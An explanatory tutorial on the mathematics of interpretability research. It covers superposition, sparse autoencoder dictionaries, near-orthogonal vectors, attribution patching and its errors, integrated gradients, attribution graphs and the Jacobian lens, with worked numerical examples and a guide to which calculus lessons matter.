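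Suppose the activation changes by (1, 0) between two inputs, and the output responds to movement along (1, 1). The whole change moves the output by (1, 0) · (1, 1) = 1. Patching along a unit vector d moves it by (d · (1, 0)) × (d · (1, 1)). This is largest, about 1.21, when d points halfway between (1, 0) and (1, 1), and the direction perpendicular to that d gives about −0.21. If the output instead responds only to (0, 1), the whole change has no effect on it, but patching along the direction halfway between (1, 0) and (0, 1) still moves it by 0.5. This second case is the illusion, and the first is a milder form of it.

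DAS usually trains a direction to make the new answer as likely as possible, which favours these halfway directions. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this in fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion weights. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching one learned direction just before the output changed the model's verdict on a film review three times as much as patching the entire activation. When they instead trained the direction to match the effect of patching the entire activation, most of the excess disappeared. They measured the effects on examples that DAS had not trained on, so overfitting to a few examples can't be the whole explanation.

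Even the direction that Makelov and colleagues present as a success removed more of the correct name's lead than patching the whole residual stream at that point did (140.7% compared with 123.6%). The direction may still be the right one, but its larger effect doesn't make it more convincing.

You can also check the activations themselves for problems. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) divides the space into parts that depend on each other as little as possible before patching any of them. In the small network, this method would rule out putting (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0) in separate parts, because both give the same reading for every input.

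*reward-lens* (2026), a software library, flags patched activations that lie unusually far from normal ones. This check is based on *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025), which the library cites as showing that some large patching effects come from pathways the model never normally uses. The library measures Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to deviations in directions where activations normally vary little. Typical distances grow with the number of dimensions. For a bell-shaped distribution in 768 dimensions, the size of GPT-2 small's residual stream, a typical distance is about 28, so without a correction for dimension, the library's default cutoff of 2 would flag nearly every ordinary activation there.

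## Superposition: more features than dimensions

Removing or replacing one feature is harder when its direction overlaps with the directions of other features. Some overlap is unavoidable when a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Interpretability researchers call representing features this way **superposition**, and many of them think language models do it. At first, the idea seems to contradict chapter 2 of the linear algebra series.

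### Giving up independence

That chapter, Sanderson's *Linear combinations, span, and basis vectors* (2016), builds up to a definition of a basis. The **span** of some vectors is the set of all points you can reach by scaling and adding them. The vectors are **linearly dependent** if you could drop one without shrinking the span, and **linearly independent** if each one adds a dimension. A basis is an independent set that spans the whole space. An n-dimensional space can hold at most n independent vectors, so the 768-dimensional residual stream of GPT-2 small can hold at most 768.

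Superposition is consistent with this rule because the feature directions are not linearly independent. Take three vectors of length 1 in the plane, at 120° to each other: A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87). Any two form a basis for the plane, and the third is a linear combination of those two. A set that spans a space and has more vectors than a basis is called **overcomplete**.

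Sanderson calls the extra vector in such a set redundant, which is right if you only want to reach every point in the plane. But if A, B and C each represent a feature, dropping C loses the feature it represents.

With all three features kept, coordinates are no longer unique. A, B and C add up to zero, so raising all three feature strengths by the same amount leaves the activation unchanged. For example, feature strengths of (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (1, 1, 0.5) both give the activation (0.25, 0.43), so every later layer gives the same output for both. This does little harm only if one of the two combinations hardly ever occurs.

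### Anthropic's toy model

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained tiny networks to find out when the trade is worthwhile. Each network takes a list of feature strengths x, compresses it into fewer numbers and tries to rebuild the list:

output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of W is one feature's direction, so the activation Wx is the sum of these directions, each scaled by its feature's strength. Wᵀ then takes the dot product of the activation with each direction, so a feature's read and write directions are the same here. The vector b adds a constant to each reading, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero.

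With A, B and C as the columns of W and b set to zero, you can follow the calculation by hand.

| Feature strengths | Activation | Readings before ReLU | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.87) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

The network recovers a single active feature exactly, because the feature's overlaps with the other two are negative and ReLU sets those overlaps to zero. When two features are active at full strength, each halves the other's recovered value. When all three are, they cancel and the network recovers none of them.

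The arrangement therefore suits features that are rarely active together. You can work out how rarely from an even smaller case, with two equally important features and one dimension. The network can store one feature and always output the average for the other, or it can store both in opposite directions, as an **antipodal pair**. Suppose each feature is active with probability p and, when active, takes a value uniformly between 0 and 1, as in the experiments of Elhage and colleagues. The total squared error averages p/3 − p²/4 if the network stores only one feature. It averages p²/3 for the pair, because errors occur only when both features are active.

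| Probability that a feature is active | Error if the network drops one feature | Error with an antipodal pair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 0.5 | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.0033 |
| 0.01 | 0.0033 | 0.000033 |

The pair is the better layout when p is below 4/7. At that value the better layout switches abruptly, which Elhage and colleagues call a phase change. They found phase changes both in exact calculations like this one and in trained networks, as they varied how often features were active and how much the second feature mattered.

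"Toy Models of Superposition" compares networks with and without ReLU, using 20 features in 5 dimensions, each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. Without ReLU, the network stored only the five most important features, however often features were active. With ReLU, it did the same when features were always active, but stored more of them as they became active less often. The less important features shared dimensions first.

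The best-known pictures come from a network that had two dimensions for five features. When the features were always active, the network stored only the two most important, at right angles. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features as two antipodal pairs, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon.

The fraction of a dimension that a feature gets is the squared length of its vector divided by the sum of all features' squared overlaps with that vector's direction, including the feature's own. In the triangle of A, B and C, each feature gets 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3. In larger networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the fractions clustered at a few values that match regular shapes: 3/4 for tetrahedra, 2/3 for triangles, 1/2 for antipodal pairs and 2/5 for pentagons. Separate shapes lay at right angles to each other, so features in one did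 not interfere with features in another.

Antipodal pairs persisted over a wide range of sparsity. One likely reason is that d dimensions hold at most 2d vectors with no positive dot product between any two, and antipodal pairs reach that limit. Adding more features causes positive interference, which ReLU alone doesn't remove. In a pentagon of unit vectors, a feature with strength 1 produces an output of 0.31 for each of its two neighbours. The network can cancel this with a negative b and longer vectors. With vectors of length 1.2 and b at −0.45, the active feature's output is 1 and its neighbours' outputs are 0, but a feature with strength 0.5 has an output of only 0.28.

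The networks also tended to place features at right angles if they always occur together. If two features never occur together, the networks tended to place them in opposite directions, where they can't interfere.

Elhage and colleagues consider it "very unclear" what carries over to real networks, and they suspect that some of the geometry is specific to the toy model. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) associates the neat shapes with networks with few dimensions and few active features, and develops an approximation for large networks.

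### What two and three dimensions hide

In the toy pictures, features overlap heavily. Any two directions in the triangle, for example, have a cosine of −0.5. Much smaller overlaps don't make room for extra features in two or three dimensions. If every angle must be between 85° and 95°, a plane fits only two vectors and three-dimensional space only three. An extra vector first fits in 12 dimensions, where 13 vectors can all be about 94.8° apart.

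Random vectors tend to be closer to perpendicular as the number of dimensions grows. The squares of a unit vector's d coordinates add up to 1, so they average 1/d, and a typical coordinate is about 1/√d in size. If you rotate the space so that a second vector lies along the first axis, the cosine between the two vectors is the first coordinate of the original vector. Two random directions therefore have a typical cosine of 0.036 in 768 dimensions and 0.016 in 4,096.

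These small overlaps add up. If k features are active at strength 1 in random directions, the reading for an inactive feature is a sum of k small numbers with random signs, with typical size √(k/d). With 20 active features, that is 0.16 in 768 dimensions and 0.07 in 4,096.

Suppose a network has 100,000 features and treats a feature as present when its reading is above 0.5. In 768 dimensions, about 100 inactive features would read above 0.5 by chance, five times the number that are active. In 4,096 dimensions, almost certainly none would. The forum post *how much superposition is there* gives a more extreme comparison, in which 10 trillion concepts in 8,192 dimensions interfere less than 100,000 concepts in 768.

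These figures describe typical combinations of features. In a bad case, all k overlaps have the same sign and add up to about k/√d, which is 0.72 for 20 features in 768 dimensions. To keep this sum below a fixed limit, d must grow with k². Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, report a nearly quadratic requirement for a linear map that must recover every combination of k active features. A method that searches for the sparsest explanation of an activation can work with d roughly proportional to k, apart from a logarithmic factor.

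In the triangle example, dot products and ReLU turn (1, 1, 0) into (0.5, 0.5, 0), which recovers A and B at only half strength. A search for the fewest features with positive strengths that add up to (0.5, 0.87) recovers both at full strength. A transformer layer reads its input with dot products, so the stricter requirement, that dot products can recover the features, is probably closer to what a model can use in one step. A researcher with the same activation and more computing time may recover more by searching.

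*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes representing a feature from making it linearly accessible. Its mathematical results allow exponentially many features in both cases, as long as only a few are active at once.

### A demonstration that needed a proof

People often cite the **Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma** to explain why so many features fit. It states that you can map any N points into a number of dimensions proportional to log(N)/ε² and keep every squared distance between them within a factor of 1 ± ε of its original value. Larsen and Nelson prove in *Optimality of the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma* that some sets of points need that many dimensions, up to a constant factor.

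The lemma gives nearly perpendicular vectors when its map is applied to the origin and N perpendicular unit vectors in N dimensions. The dot product of two vectors depends only on their lengths and the distance between them. The map barely changes these, so the dot product of any two of the vectors stays within 2ε of zero. N, the number of nearly perpendicular vectors, can grow exponentially with the dimension of the space the map sends them to.

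The lemma concerns only pairs of points, so it doesn't limit the total interference when many features are active. It also doesn't imply that training will find such an arrangement. The blog post *Longest path search* points out that compressing a given set of points faithfully and counting how many vectors fit are related but different problems.

Its estimates are also poor at the dimensions used in many real models. Luisto (2025), in *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors*, finds that results of this type are of little use below several thousand dimensions. A common version guarantees room for 100,000 vectors at angles between 85° and 95° only when there are at least about 54,000 dimensions, although far fewer dimensions are enough.

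Sanderson ran into this problem himself. *How might LLMs store facts* (Sanderson, 2024), a later lesson in his series on neural networks, explains superposition with a demonstration in 100 dimensions. He started with 10,000 random vectors and used a program to adjust them until they seemed nearly perpendicular. The plot appeared to show that the angle between every pair was between 89° and 91°.

He now admits in the written version that the code was wrong. It hardly penalised pairs of vectors that pointed in the same or opposite directions, and some pairs ended up that way, hidden at the edges of the plot. A plot like this can look convincing even if the vectors are just 100 copies of each of 100 perpendicular directions, because 99% of the pairs are still at exactly 90°.

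A short proof shows that the original claim cannot be true. If the 10,000 vectors are the columns of a matrix V, then VᵀV contains all their dot products.

1. V has only 100 rows, so VᵀV has a rank of at most 100 and at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues. These add up to 10,000, the sum of the diagonal entries.
2. The squares of all the entries have the same sum as the squares of the eigenvalues. That sum is smallest when the eigenvalues are equal, so it is at least 100 × 100² = 1,000,000.
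3. The diagonal contributes only 10,000. The other 99,990,000 entries must contribute at least 990,000, an average of about 0.0099 each.

At least one pair must therefore have a cosine with an absolute value of at least 0.0995, so the pair is at least 5.7° away from perpendicular. By the same argument, 100 dimensions can hold at most 103 vectors if every pair must be between 89° and 91° apart.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) repeats the mistake, citing Sanderson for the claim that 100 dimensions easily hold 100,000 vectors with every pair at an angle between 88° and 92°. The proof gives a limit of 113 vectors.

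Sanderson's correction includes estimates from a viewer, Nick Yoder. One is that 12,288 dimensions, the width of GPT-3, can hold well over 40 billion vectors at angles of at least 85° to each other. This is plausible because two random vectors in that space have only about a 4 in 10²² chance of forming an angle outside the range of 85° to 95°, and 40 billion vectors make about 8 × 10²⁰ pairs.

Yoder also estimates that the range from 89° to 91° doesn't become interesting until there are more than 250,000 dimensions. That may be true of random vectors, but carefully designed sets need far fewer dimensions. In four dimensions, the four axes and the eight vectors of the form (½, ±½, ±½, ±½) make a set of 12 in which the cosine between any two vectors is 0, ½ or −½. Kerdock codes, from coding theory, extend this pattern to every dimension that is a power of 4. In 4,096 dimensions they give about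 8.4 million vectors, with the angle between any two falling between 89.1° and 90.9°.

Sanderson's broader point still holds, since the number of nearly perpendicular vectors does grow exponentially. But the vectors in a real model need not be spread out like this. Luisto measured the cosines between the stored token vectors of GPT-2 small and found an average of 0.27, where random directions would average 0. You would get that average if all the vectors shared a common component of about half their length. Tokens aren't features, so this doesn't refute superposition, but it does show that you have to measure a model's geometry rather than infer it from what is possible.

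### Why a sparse autoencoder's dictionary is not a basis

If a model's features are in superposition, no change of basis can give each feature its own axis, because there aren't enough axes. Researchers therefore use sparse autoencoders, which are trained to find more directions than the space has dimensions.

A sparse autoencoder is close to the toy model in reverse. Its encoder multiplies an activation by a matrix, adds a constant vector and applies ReLU or a similar function, which produces a long list of strengths that are mostly zero. Its decoder multiplies each strength by its own vector and adds the results to rebuild the activation. These vectors are the dictionary, and each one, together with its strength, is a **latent**. Training reduces the squared error of the rebuilt activation plus a penalty, often the sum of the strengths.

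In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) used dictionaries of up to 98,304 vectors for the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small's residual stream. At least 97,536 vectors in the largest dictionary are redundant in the sense of chapter 2, so there are infinitely many ways to write any activation as a combination of the dictionary's vectors. The penalty favours combinations with few vectors or small strengths, so the result depends on the penalty and the dictionary size as well as on the model.

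For example, suppose a model represents "blue" as (1, 0) and "square" as (0, 1), so a blue square is (1, 1). A dictionary with one entry for each feature represents the blue square with two strengths of 1, for a penalty of 2. A larger dictionary can also include a "blue square" entry at (0.71, 0.71), which represents it with a single strength of 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41. The lower penalty pushes training toward the combined entry, even though the model has two separate features.

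Leask and colleagues tested whether dictionaries contain canonical units, meaning a unique and complete list of features that do not break down any further. They first compared dictionaries of different sizes for layer 8 of GPT-2 small by adding latents from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and checking whether the rebuilt activations improved. Latents with no close match in the smaller dictionary usually improved them. For example, the dictionary of 1,536 latents had one for "make sure", but the nearest latents in the dictionary of 768 had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to it. Of the 1,536 latents, 657 had no close match, so the smaller dictionary was missing information.

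They then tried to break latents into parts by training a second sparse autoencoder on the vectors of a dictionary with 49,152 entries. It represented each vector as a sum of about four vectors from a dictionary of 2,304. The latent for Albert Einstein split into parts for science, famous people, space, Germany, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the correct latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

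The evidence that smaller dictionaries are incomplete is stronger than the evidence that large ones contain only compounds. The second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variation in its input vectors, so an Einstein latent may include something that its parts leave out. The study also covers only two models and no very large dictionaries. Still, dictionaries of different sizes clearly give different sets of features, and the error kept falling up to the largest size, so no size stood out as the right one. Leask and colleagues suggest choosing the size to suit the task.

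### Evidence from real language models

It is hard to tell whether language models use superposition, because nobody has a list of their true features. Researchers know the toy model's features because they chose them. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) concludes from such models only that superposition happens in at least some situations.

The most direct argument for superposition in real models uses sparse autoencoders. *Representational Capacity* (2026) notes that researchers have extracted millions of interpretable features from Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model with far fewer dimensions. It concludes that the features must be nearly perpendicular to each other.

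But the researchers chose the size of the dictionary, so a large number of latents doesn't by itself show that the model has that many features. The count is too high if large dictionaries contain compounds such as "blue square", or where several latents trace one curved feature, as with the character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A large number of vectors also don't have to be nearly perpendicular, since many of them could point in almost the same direction, as the vectors of related latents often do.

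Another common argument for superposition is that some neurons respond to several unrelated properties. Superposition would explain this, but Shi and colleagues note that a rotation would too. In the tiny network with "French" and "formal" directions, for example, both coordinates respond to both features, although the two directions are perpendicular. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by the feature directions. The directions must overlap, and a decoder of a stated type must still recover each feature with a stated accuracy.

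*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports that random data can also produce nearly perpendicular directions, so finding them isn't conclusive either.

The way models improve with size is another kind of evidence for superposition. The average squared cosine between random directions is 1/d, so doubling the width should halve the squared error from interference. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) uses this to explain why wider models make better predictions, and the errors of several openly available models fit the pattern. This evidence doesn't depend on a dictionary, but it is indirect, because developers usually add layers and training data along with width, and other theories also predict smooth improvement.

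In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Shi and colleagues compare sparse autoencoders with random baselines. They report that autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. A high score on those evaluations is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the model's own features.

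*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still describes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. It also reports that many latents are much easier to interpret than single neurons, and that changing some of them changes what the model does. These interventions are better evidence that the model uses a direction than a clear description of when the direction is active is, but they don't show how many other features share the same space.

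## Calculus: from slopes to gradients through a network

Changing an activation and rerunning a model gives good evidence of what the model uses, but each change needs its own run. Calculus lets researchers estimate the effects of millions of changes from two runs and one backward pass through the network. It also gives a matrix that closely approximates a nonlinear layer near one input.

### What the calculus series covers

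The calculus series explains derivatives by showing how much a function's output changes when you nudge its input. If you raise x from 3 to 3.001, x² rises from 9 to 9.006001, an increase of 6.001 times the nudge. The smaller the nudge, the closer this ratio gets to 6, the derivative of x² at 3. The chain rule gives the effect of a nudge that passes through several functions in turn. Integrals add up many small pieces, and Taylor series use a function's derivatives at one point to approximate it nearby.

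Almost every function in the series has one input and one output. Lesson 7, on implicit differentiation, considers functions with several inputs and tiny nudges to each. Lesson 16 treats a derivative as the amount by which a function stretches or squashes the number line near a point, a picture that 3Blue1Brown says "generalizes more nicely to topics beyond calculus". But no lesson teaches partial derivatives, gradients, Jacobians or the chain rule for many variables.

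Sanderson's videos for Khan Academy's multivariable course fill part of this gap, and 3Blue1Brown's neural network series has a chapter on the calculus of backpropagation. The *Calculus help topic* from fast.ai, a free deep learning course, refers students who have missed or forgotten derivatives and the chain rule to both 3Blue1Brown's calculus series and "the relevant bits of Khan Academy".

### The derivative of a layer is a matrix

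Nanda and Smith want newcomers to see that backpropagation is just the chain rule for functions of many variables. To understand this after the calculus series, you need three definitions.

- A **partial derivative** is the rate at which an output changes when you nudge one input and hold the others still.
- The **gradient** of a single output is the list of its partial derivatives, one for each input.
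- The **Jacobian** of a function with several outputs has one row for each output, and each row is that output's gradient.

The Jacobian at a given input is the matrix that best approximates how a small change in the input changes the outputs. If a layer only multiplies by a matrix W, its Jacobian is W. ReLU acts on each number separately, so its Jacobian is zero off the diagonal and has a 1 on the diagonal for each positive number and a 0 for each negative one.

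Here is a small network with two layers and the input (1, 2).

1. The first matrix, with rows (2, 1), (1, −1) and (1, 1), gives (4, −1, 3).
2. ReLU turns this into (4, 0, 3).
3. The second matrix has the single row (3, 5, −2), so the output is 12 + 0 − 6 = 6.

To find how the output responds to the input, multiply the Jacobians, starting from the output.

1. The row (3, 5, −2) gives the output's response to the three numbers after ReLU.
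2. Multiplying by ReLU's Jacobian, with 1, 0 and 1 on its diagonal, gives (3, 0, −2), the response to the three numbers before ReLU.
3. Multiplying by the first matrix gives 3 × (2, 1) + 0 × (1, −1) − 2 × (1, 1) = (4, 1).

The gradient is (4, 1). We can check the first entry by raising the first input by 0.01, to 1.01. The three numbers become 4.02, −0.99 and 3.01, and the output becomes 12.06 − 6.02 = 6.04, a rise of 0.04, or 4 times the change in the input.

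The chain rule for many variables is therefore matrix multiplication, the same operation that composes linear maps. But a nonlinear layer's Jacobian depends on the input. If another input made the middle number positive, the 0 on ReLU's diagonal would become a 1 and the product would change.

**Backpropagation** multiplies the matrices starting from the output, which gives the same answer as starting from the input but takes far less computation. Because a network's error is one number, backpropagation can start with a single row and never needs to multiply two large matrices. Multiplying a row by a 768 by 768 matrix takes about 590,000 multiplications, while multiplying two matrices of that size takes about 453 million.

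Backpropagation also finds the gradient for every number inside the network as it works backward. Training uses these to get the gradient for each weight. In the example, the weight 2 in the first row multiplies the input 1 and contributes to a number whose gradient is 3, so the weight's gradient is 3 × 1 = 3. Interpretability researchers more often keep the weights fixed and use the gradients for the activations.

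### Attribution patching

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposes a cheap way to estimate how much activation patching would change a score, such as the correct name's lead in the name task. If the activation is a in the first run and a′ in the second, the estimated effect of replacing a with a′ is

(a′ − a) · (the gradient of the score at a)

This is the first-order term of a Taylor series, which treats the score as changing linearly in the direction of the patch. You don't have to choose an inner product, because the gradient is a read direction and a′ − a is a difference between activations.

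One backward pass provides the gradients for all activations at once. Nanda estimates that for GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2, patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt would take about 30,000 times as much computation as attribution patching. This reduction in computation matters even more for single neurons. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron activations for one 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights.

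The estimate can fail completely if the patch crosses a bend. In the small network, suppose you patch the middle number before ReLU from −1 to 2. ReLU's slope at −1 is 0, so the estimated change is 0 × 3 = 0. But ReLU's output rises from 0 to 2, and the network's output rises from 6 to 16. Patching in the other direction, from 2 to −1, gives an estimated change in ReLU's output of 1 × (−3) = −3, but the true change is −2.

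Softmax causes a similar problem when an attention head puts almost all its attention on one token. Suppose a head can attend to two tokens with scores of 10 and 0, so the first gets a weight of about 0.99995. If a patch lowers the first token's score from 10 to −10, its weight falls almost to zero, but the slope at the start is so small that attribution patching predicts a fall of only 0.0009. Kramár and colleagues fix this by recalculating the softmax exactly for each patched query or key and using gradients only for the rest of the model.

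They also found that a component's direct and indirect effects can nearly cancel. Suppose a component raises the score by 1 directly and lowers it by 0.9 through a later layer, for a total effect of 0.1. If the estimate of the indirect effect is 10% too large, the estimated total is 0.01. They address this by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time and averaging the sizes of the resulting estimates.

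Nanda worries more about missing an important component than about flagging an unimportant one. He wants researchers to use attribution patching to make a shortlist of components and then test it with real patches. Those tests would remove false alarms but would not recover components the shortlist missed.

### Integrated gradients

**Integrated gradients** averages the slope over the path from a to a′ instead of using only the slope at the starting point. From −1 to 2, ReLU's slope is 0 for a third of the path and 1 for the rest, so the average is 2/3. Multiplying that by the distance, 3, gives 2, the true change in ReLU's output.

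This works because, by the fundamental theorem of calculus, integrating a function's slope from one point to another gives the total change in the function. When the activation has many dimensions, you integrate the dot product of the gradient and the patch along a straight path.

In practice, a computer samples the gradient at a limited number of points. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) splits the path into equal steps and uses the gradient at the middle of each. For the ReLU example, two steps give 1.5, ten give 2.1 and a hundred give 2.01. Smooth functions usually need fewer steps than functions with a sharp bend.

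Another option is to keep the next term of the Taylor series, which uses second derivatives. For x² between 3 and 4, the slope at 3 predicts a rise of 6, but the true rise is 7. The second derivative is 2, so the second-order term adds the missing 1 (½ × 2 × 1²). With many inputs, the second derivatives form a matrix called the **Hessian**. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) adds ½δᵀHδ to the estimate, where δ is the patch and H is the Hessian. This doesn't require building the whole Hessian, because an extra backward pass computes Hδ directly.

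This correction doesn't change the estimate for ReLU at −1, because the second derivative there is also 0. Zhang and Wang's multi-step version recalculates both derivatives at several points along the path. Five steps would give an estimate of 1.8 for the ReLU example.

### How accurate the estimates are

In Nanda's own test, on the name task in GPT-2 small, the estimates were good for attention heads and most layers' outputs but poor for the first MLP layer and the residual stream as a whole. He thinks this is because a straight-line estimate is accurate only for small changes, and replacing the whole stream is a large one.

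In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) estimated the importance of connections between components, but their estimates matched real patching only weakly. The real effects explained only 27% of the variation in the estimates, which were typically about twice the size of the real effects. They still report that the method outperformed all existing automated ways of finding the parts of a model responsible for a task. Finding those parts depends mainly on ranking the important connections near the top, so estimates can be useful even when their sizes are wrong.

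Zhang and Wang measured attribution patching's error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. Across 14 pairs of models and tasks, the error ran from 7% to 69%. The table gives some of their results.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
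| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| GPT-2, larger number | 44.1% | 33.8% | 23.3% | 33.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% | 63.9% |

Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to how later layers respond to the patch. They found almost no correlation (0.04) between the curvature of a neuron's own function and that of the full network, so the ReLU example shows how an estimate can fail but doesn't explain most real errors.

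Curvature alone does not easily explain the results on facts. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the error of integrated gradients should disappear with enough steps, yet ten steps barely reduced it in Pythia. Either the score changes very unevenly along the path, or something else, such as a mismatch between the two measurements, causes much of the error.

Attribution patching often ranks components more accurately than it estimates their individual effects. On GPT-2's name task, it recovered 19 of the 20 most important heads. But it ranked a head that detects repeated tokens 27th, when that head's true effect was the 7th largest.

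The errors also follow patterns that researchers can use. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of the error in a test on GPT-2, and that many components' errors have the same sign on a single prompt. They therefore actually patch a small sample of components and shift all the other estimates by the sample's median error. In Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time to actually patch the components with the largest estimates.

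Good results on one model may not carry over to another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compares the two methods in models that control robots. In one of these models, π0.5, it finds no significant correlation between estimated and real effects (r = 0.089). When directions in the instructions were changed, attribution patching predicted a large positive effect, but the real effect was negative.

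### Attribution graphs

Researchers can also avoid the error by changing what they measure. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) presents **attribution graphs**, which show how features inside a model contribute to each other and to the output on one prompt.

They first train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns to imitate a model's MLP layers. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and helps to produce the MLP outputs from that layer onwards. For the prompt in question, they then hold three things fixed at the values from the real run:

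- the attention weights
- the numbers that normalisation divides by
- the errors in the transcoder's imitation of the MLP layers

Only additions and matrix multiplications now lie between one feature and the next, so the input to each feature is an exact sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens, and errors. To calculate one feature's contribution to a later one, Ameisen and colleagues multiply together the earlier feature's strength, its write vector, the Jacobian of the frozen network, and the later feature's read vector.

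For example, suppose the stream contains only the output of an earlier feature, which has a strength of 2 and writes along (1, 1). The stream is then (2, 2), and RMSNorm divides it by its root mean square, 2, to give (1, 1). If a later feature reads with (3, −1), the contribution is 3 − 1 = 2.

This sum is exact for the original run but may not predict what happens if the earlier feature changes. If you double the feature's strength with the divisor fixed at 2, the contribution doubles to 4. In the real model, the stream becomes (4, 4), normalisation divides by 4, and the later feature still receives 2.

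*Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025) also freezes parts of the activation functions, treating them as constants. The resulting Jacobian reproduces a model's output almost exactly for one input, but it has the same limitation. Swish, a common activation function, multiplies x by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on x. At x = 2, that number is 0.88, so the output is 1.76. Freezing the 0.88 preserves this output but gives a slope of 0.88, while Swish's true slope at 2 is 1.09.

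Ameisen and colleagues therefore treat their graphs as hypotheses and test them on the original model. In an 18-layer model, a feature's estimated influence on other features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing it. When they changed activations in both the frozen and the original model, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The match got much worse over further layers.

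Freezing attention leaves out why a head attends where it does, as it did in Elhage and colleagues' small transformers. When an induction head completes a second mention of "Aunt Sally", the attribution graph shows only that "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally". On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to a feature for text after "(B)" but doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as correct.

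The graph also doesn't explain the fixed errors, so any information they contain is missing from the explanation. When a user asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for password-stealing software in scrambled capital letters, nearly all the nodes for the scrambled words were errors, so the researchers couldn't trace the model's refusal back to the request. The graphs also omit inactive features by default, even though a model's behavior may depend on a feature having been switched off.

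### The J-space

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026) averages Jacobians over many texts to find which words an activation makes a model more likely to produce.

For each layer, the researchers calculate Jacobians that describe how a small change in the residual stream affects the final layer at the same position and all later ones. They average these Jacobians over positions and 1,000 prompts to get one matrix for each layer. Multiplying the matrix that scores the next token by this average gives the vectors of the **Jacobian lens**, or J-lens, one for each token in the vocabulary. The dot product of an activation with the vector for "soccer" estimates how strongly the activation inclines the model to produce that word, now or later.

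An older method, the logit lens, skips the Jacobian and applies the scoring matrix directly to an intermediate layer's activation. This works reasonably well near the end of the model, where few layers remain to change the activation.

The **J-space** is the set of points you can reach by adding a small number of J-lens vectors, typically up to 25, each multiplied by a nonnegative number. It is not a subspace, since the vectors outnumber the dimensions and could probably reach every point without a limit on how many you used.

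The researchers asked Claude models to think of something, such as a sport, and then name it. They split the vector for each concept into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. Swapping the J-space parts of two concepts brought the swapped-in concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainders. The J-space part accounted for a median of 6% to 7% of a concept vector's variance. This is strong evidence that the J-space directions matter for what the model reports, even though they come from a linear estimate.

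However, averaging can hide effects that cancel out. For example, the layer in the section on matrices that turns both 3 and −3 into 3 has a slope of 1 at 3 and −1 at −3. The average is 0, as if the output didn't depend on the input. The J-lens can likewise miss a direction that makes a word more likely in some contexts and less likely in others. It also covers only single-token concepts, and its results are mostly uninterpretable in the first third of the model.

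### How much of the calculus series to watch

An interpretability student needs lesson 2, on the derivative, and lesson 5, on the chain rule. Lessons 7 and 16 are good preparation for partial derivatives and Jacobians. Taylor series, in lesson 14, matter more in interpretability than in most machine learning, because attribution patching's errors come from the Taylor terms it drops. The first of those terms contains second derivatives, which lesson 13 introduces.

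The two integration lessons can wait. Lesson 12 is the more useful one for interpretability because it explains the fundamental theorem through the average slope of a function, which is what integrated gradients calculates. The lessons on powers, trigonometric functions and limits matter much less, since PyTorch finds the derivatives.

That is about half the series, and it still leaves out gradients and Jacobians. Someone short of time would do better to learn those from the Khan Academy course than to finish the rest. They can check their understanding by computing the gradient of a two-layer network by hand and comparing it with PyTorch's result.

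## Whether watching the videos teaches usable mathematics

A student who can compute a gradient by hand and match PyTorch's result has learned something usable, but following a video about derivatives is much easier. Nobody seems to have published a test of what people can do after watching 3Blue1Brown's linear algebra or calculus series, let alone whether they do better interpretability research. The nearest evidence comes from other videos and lectures, mostly on other subjects.

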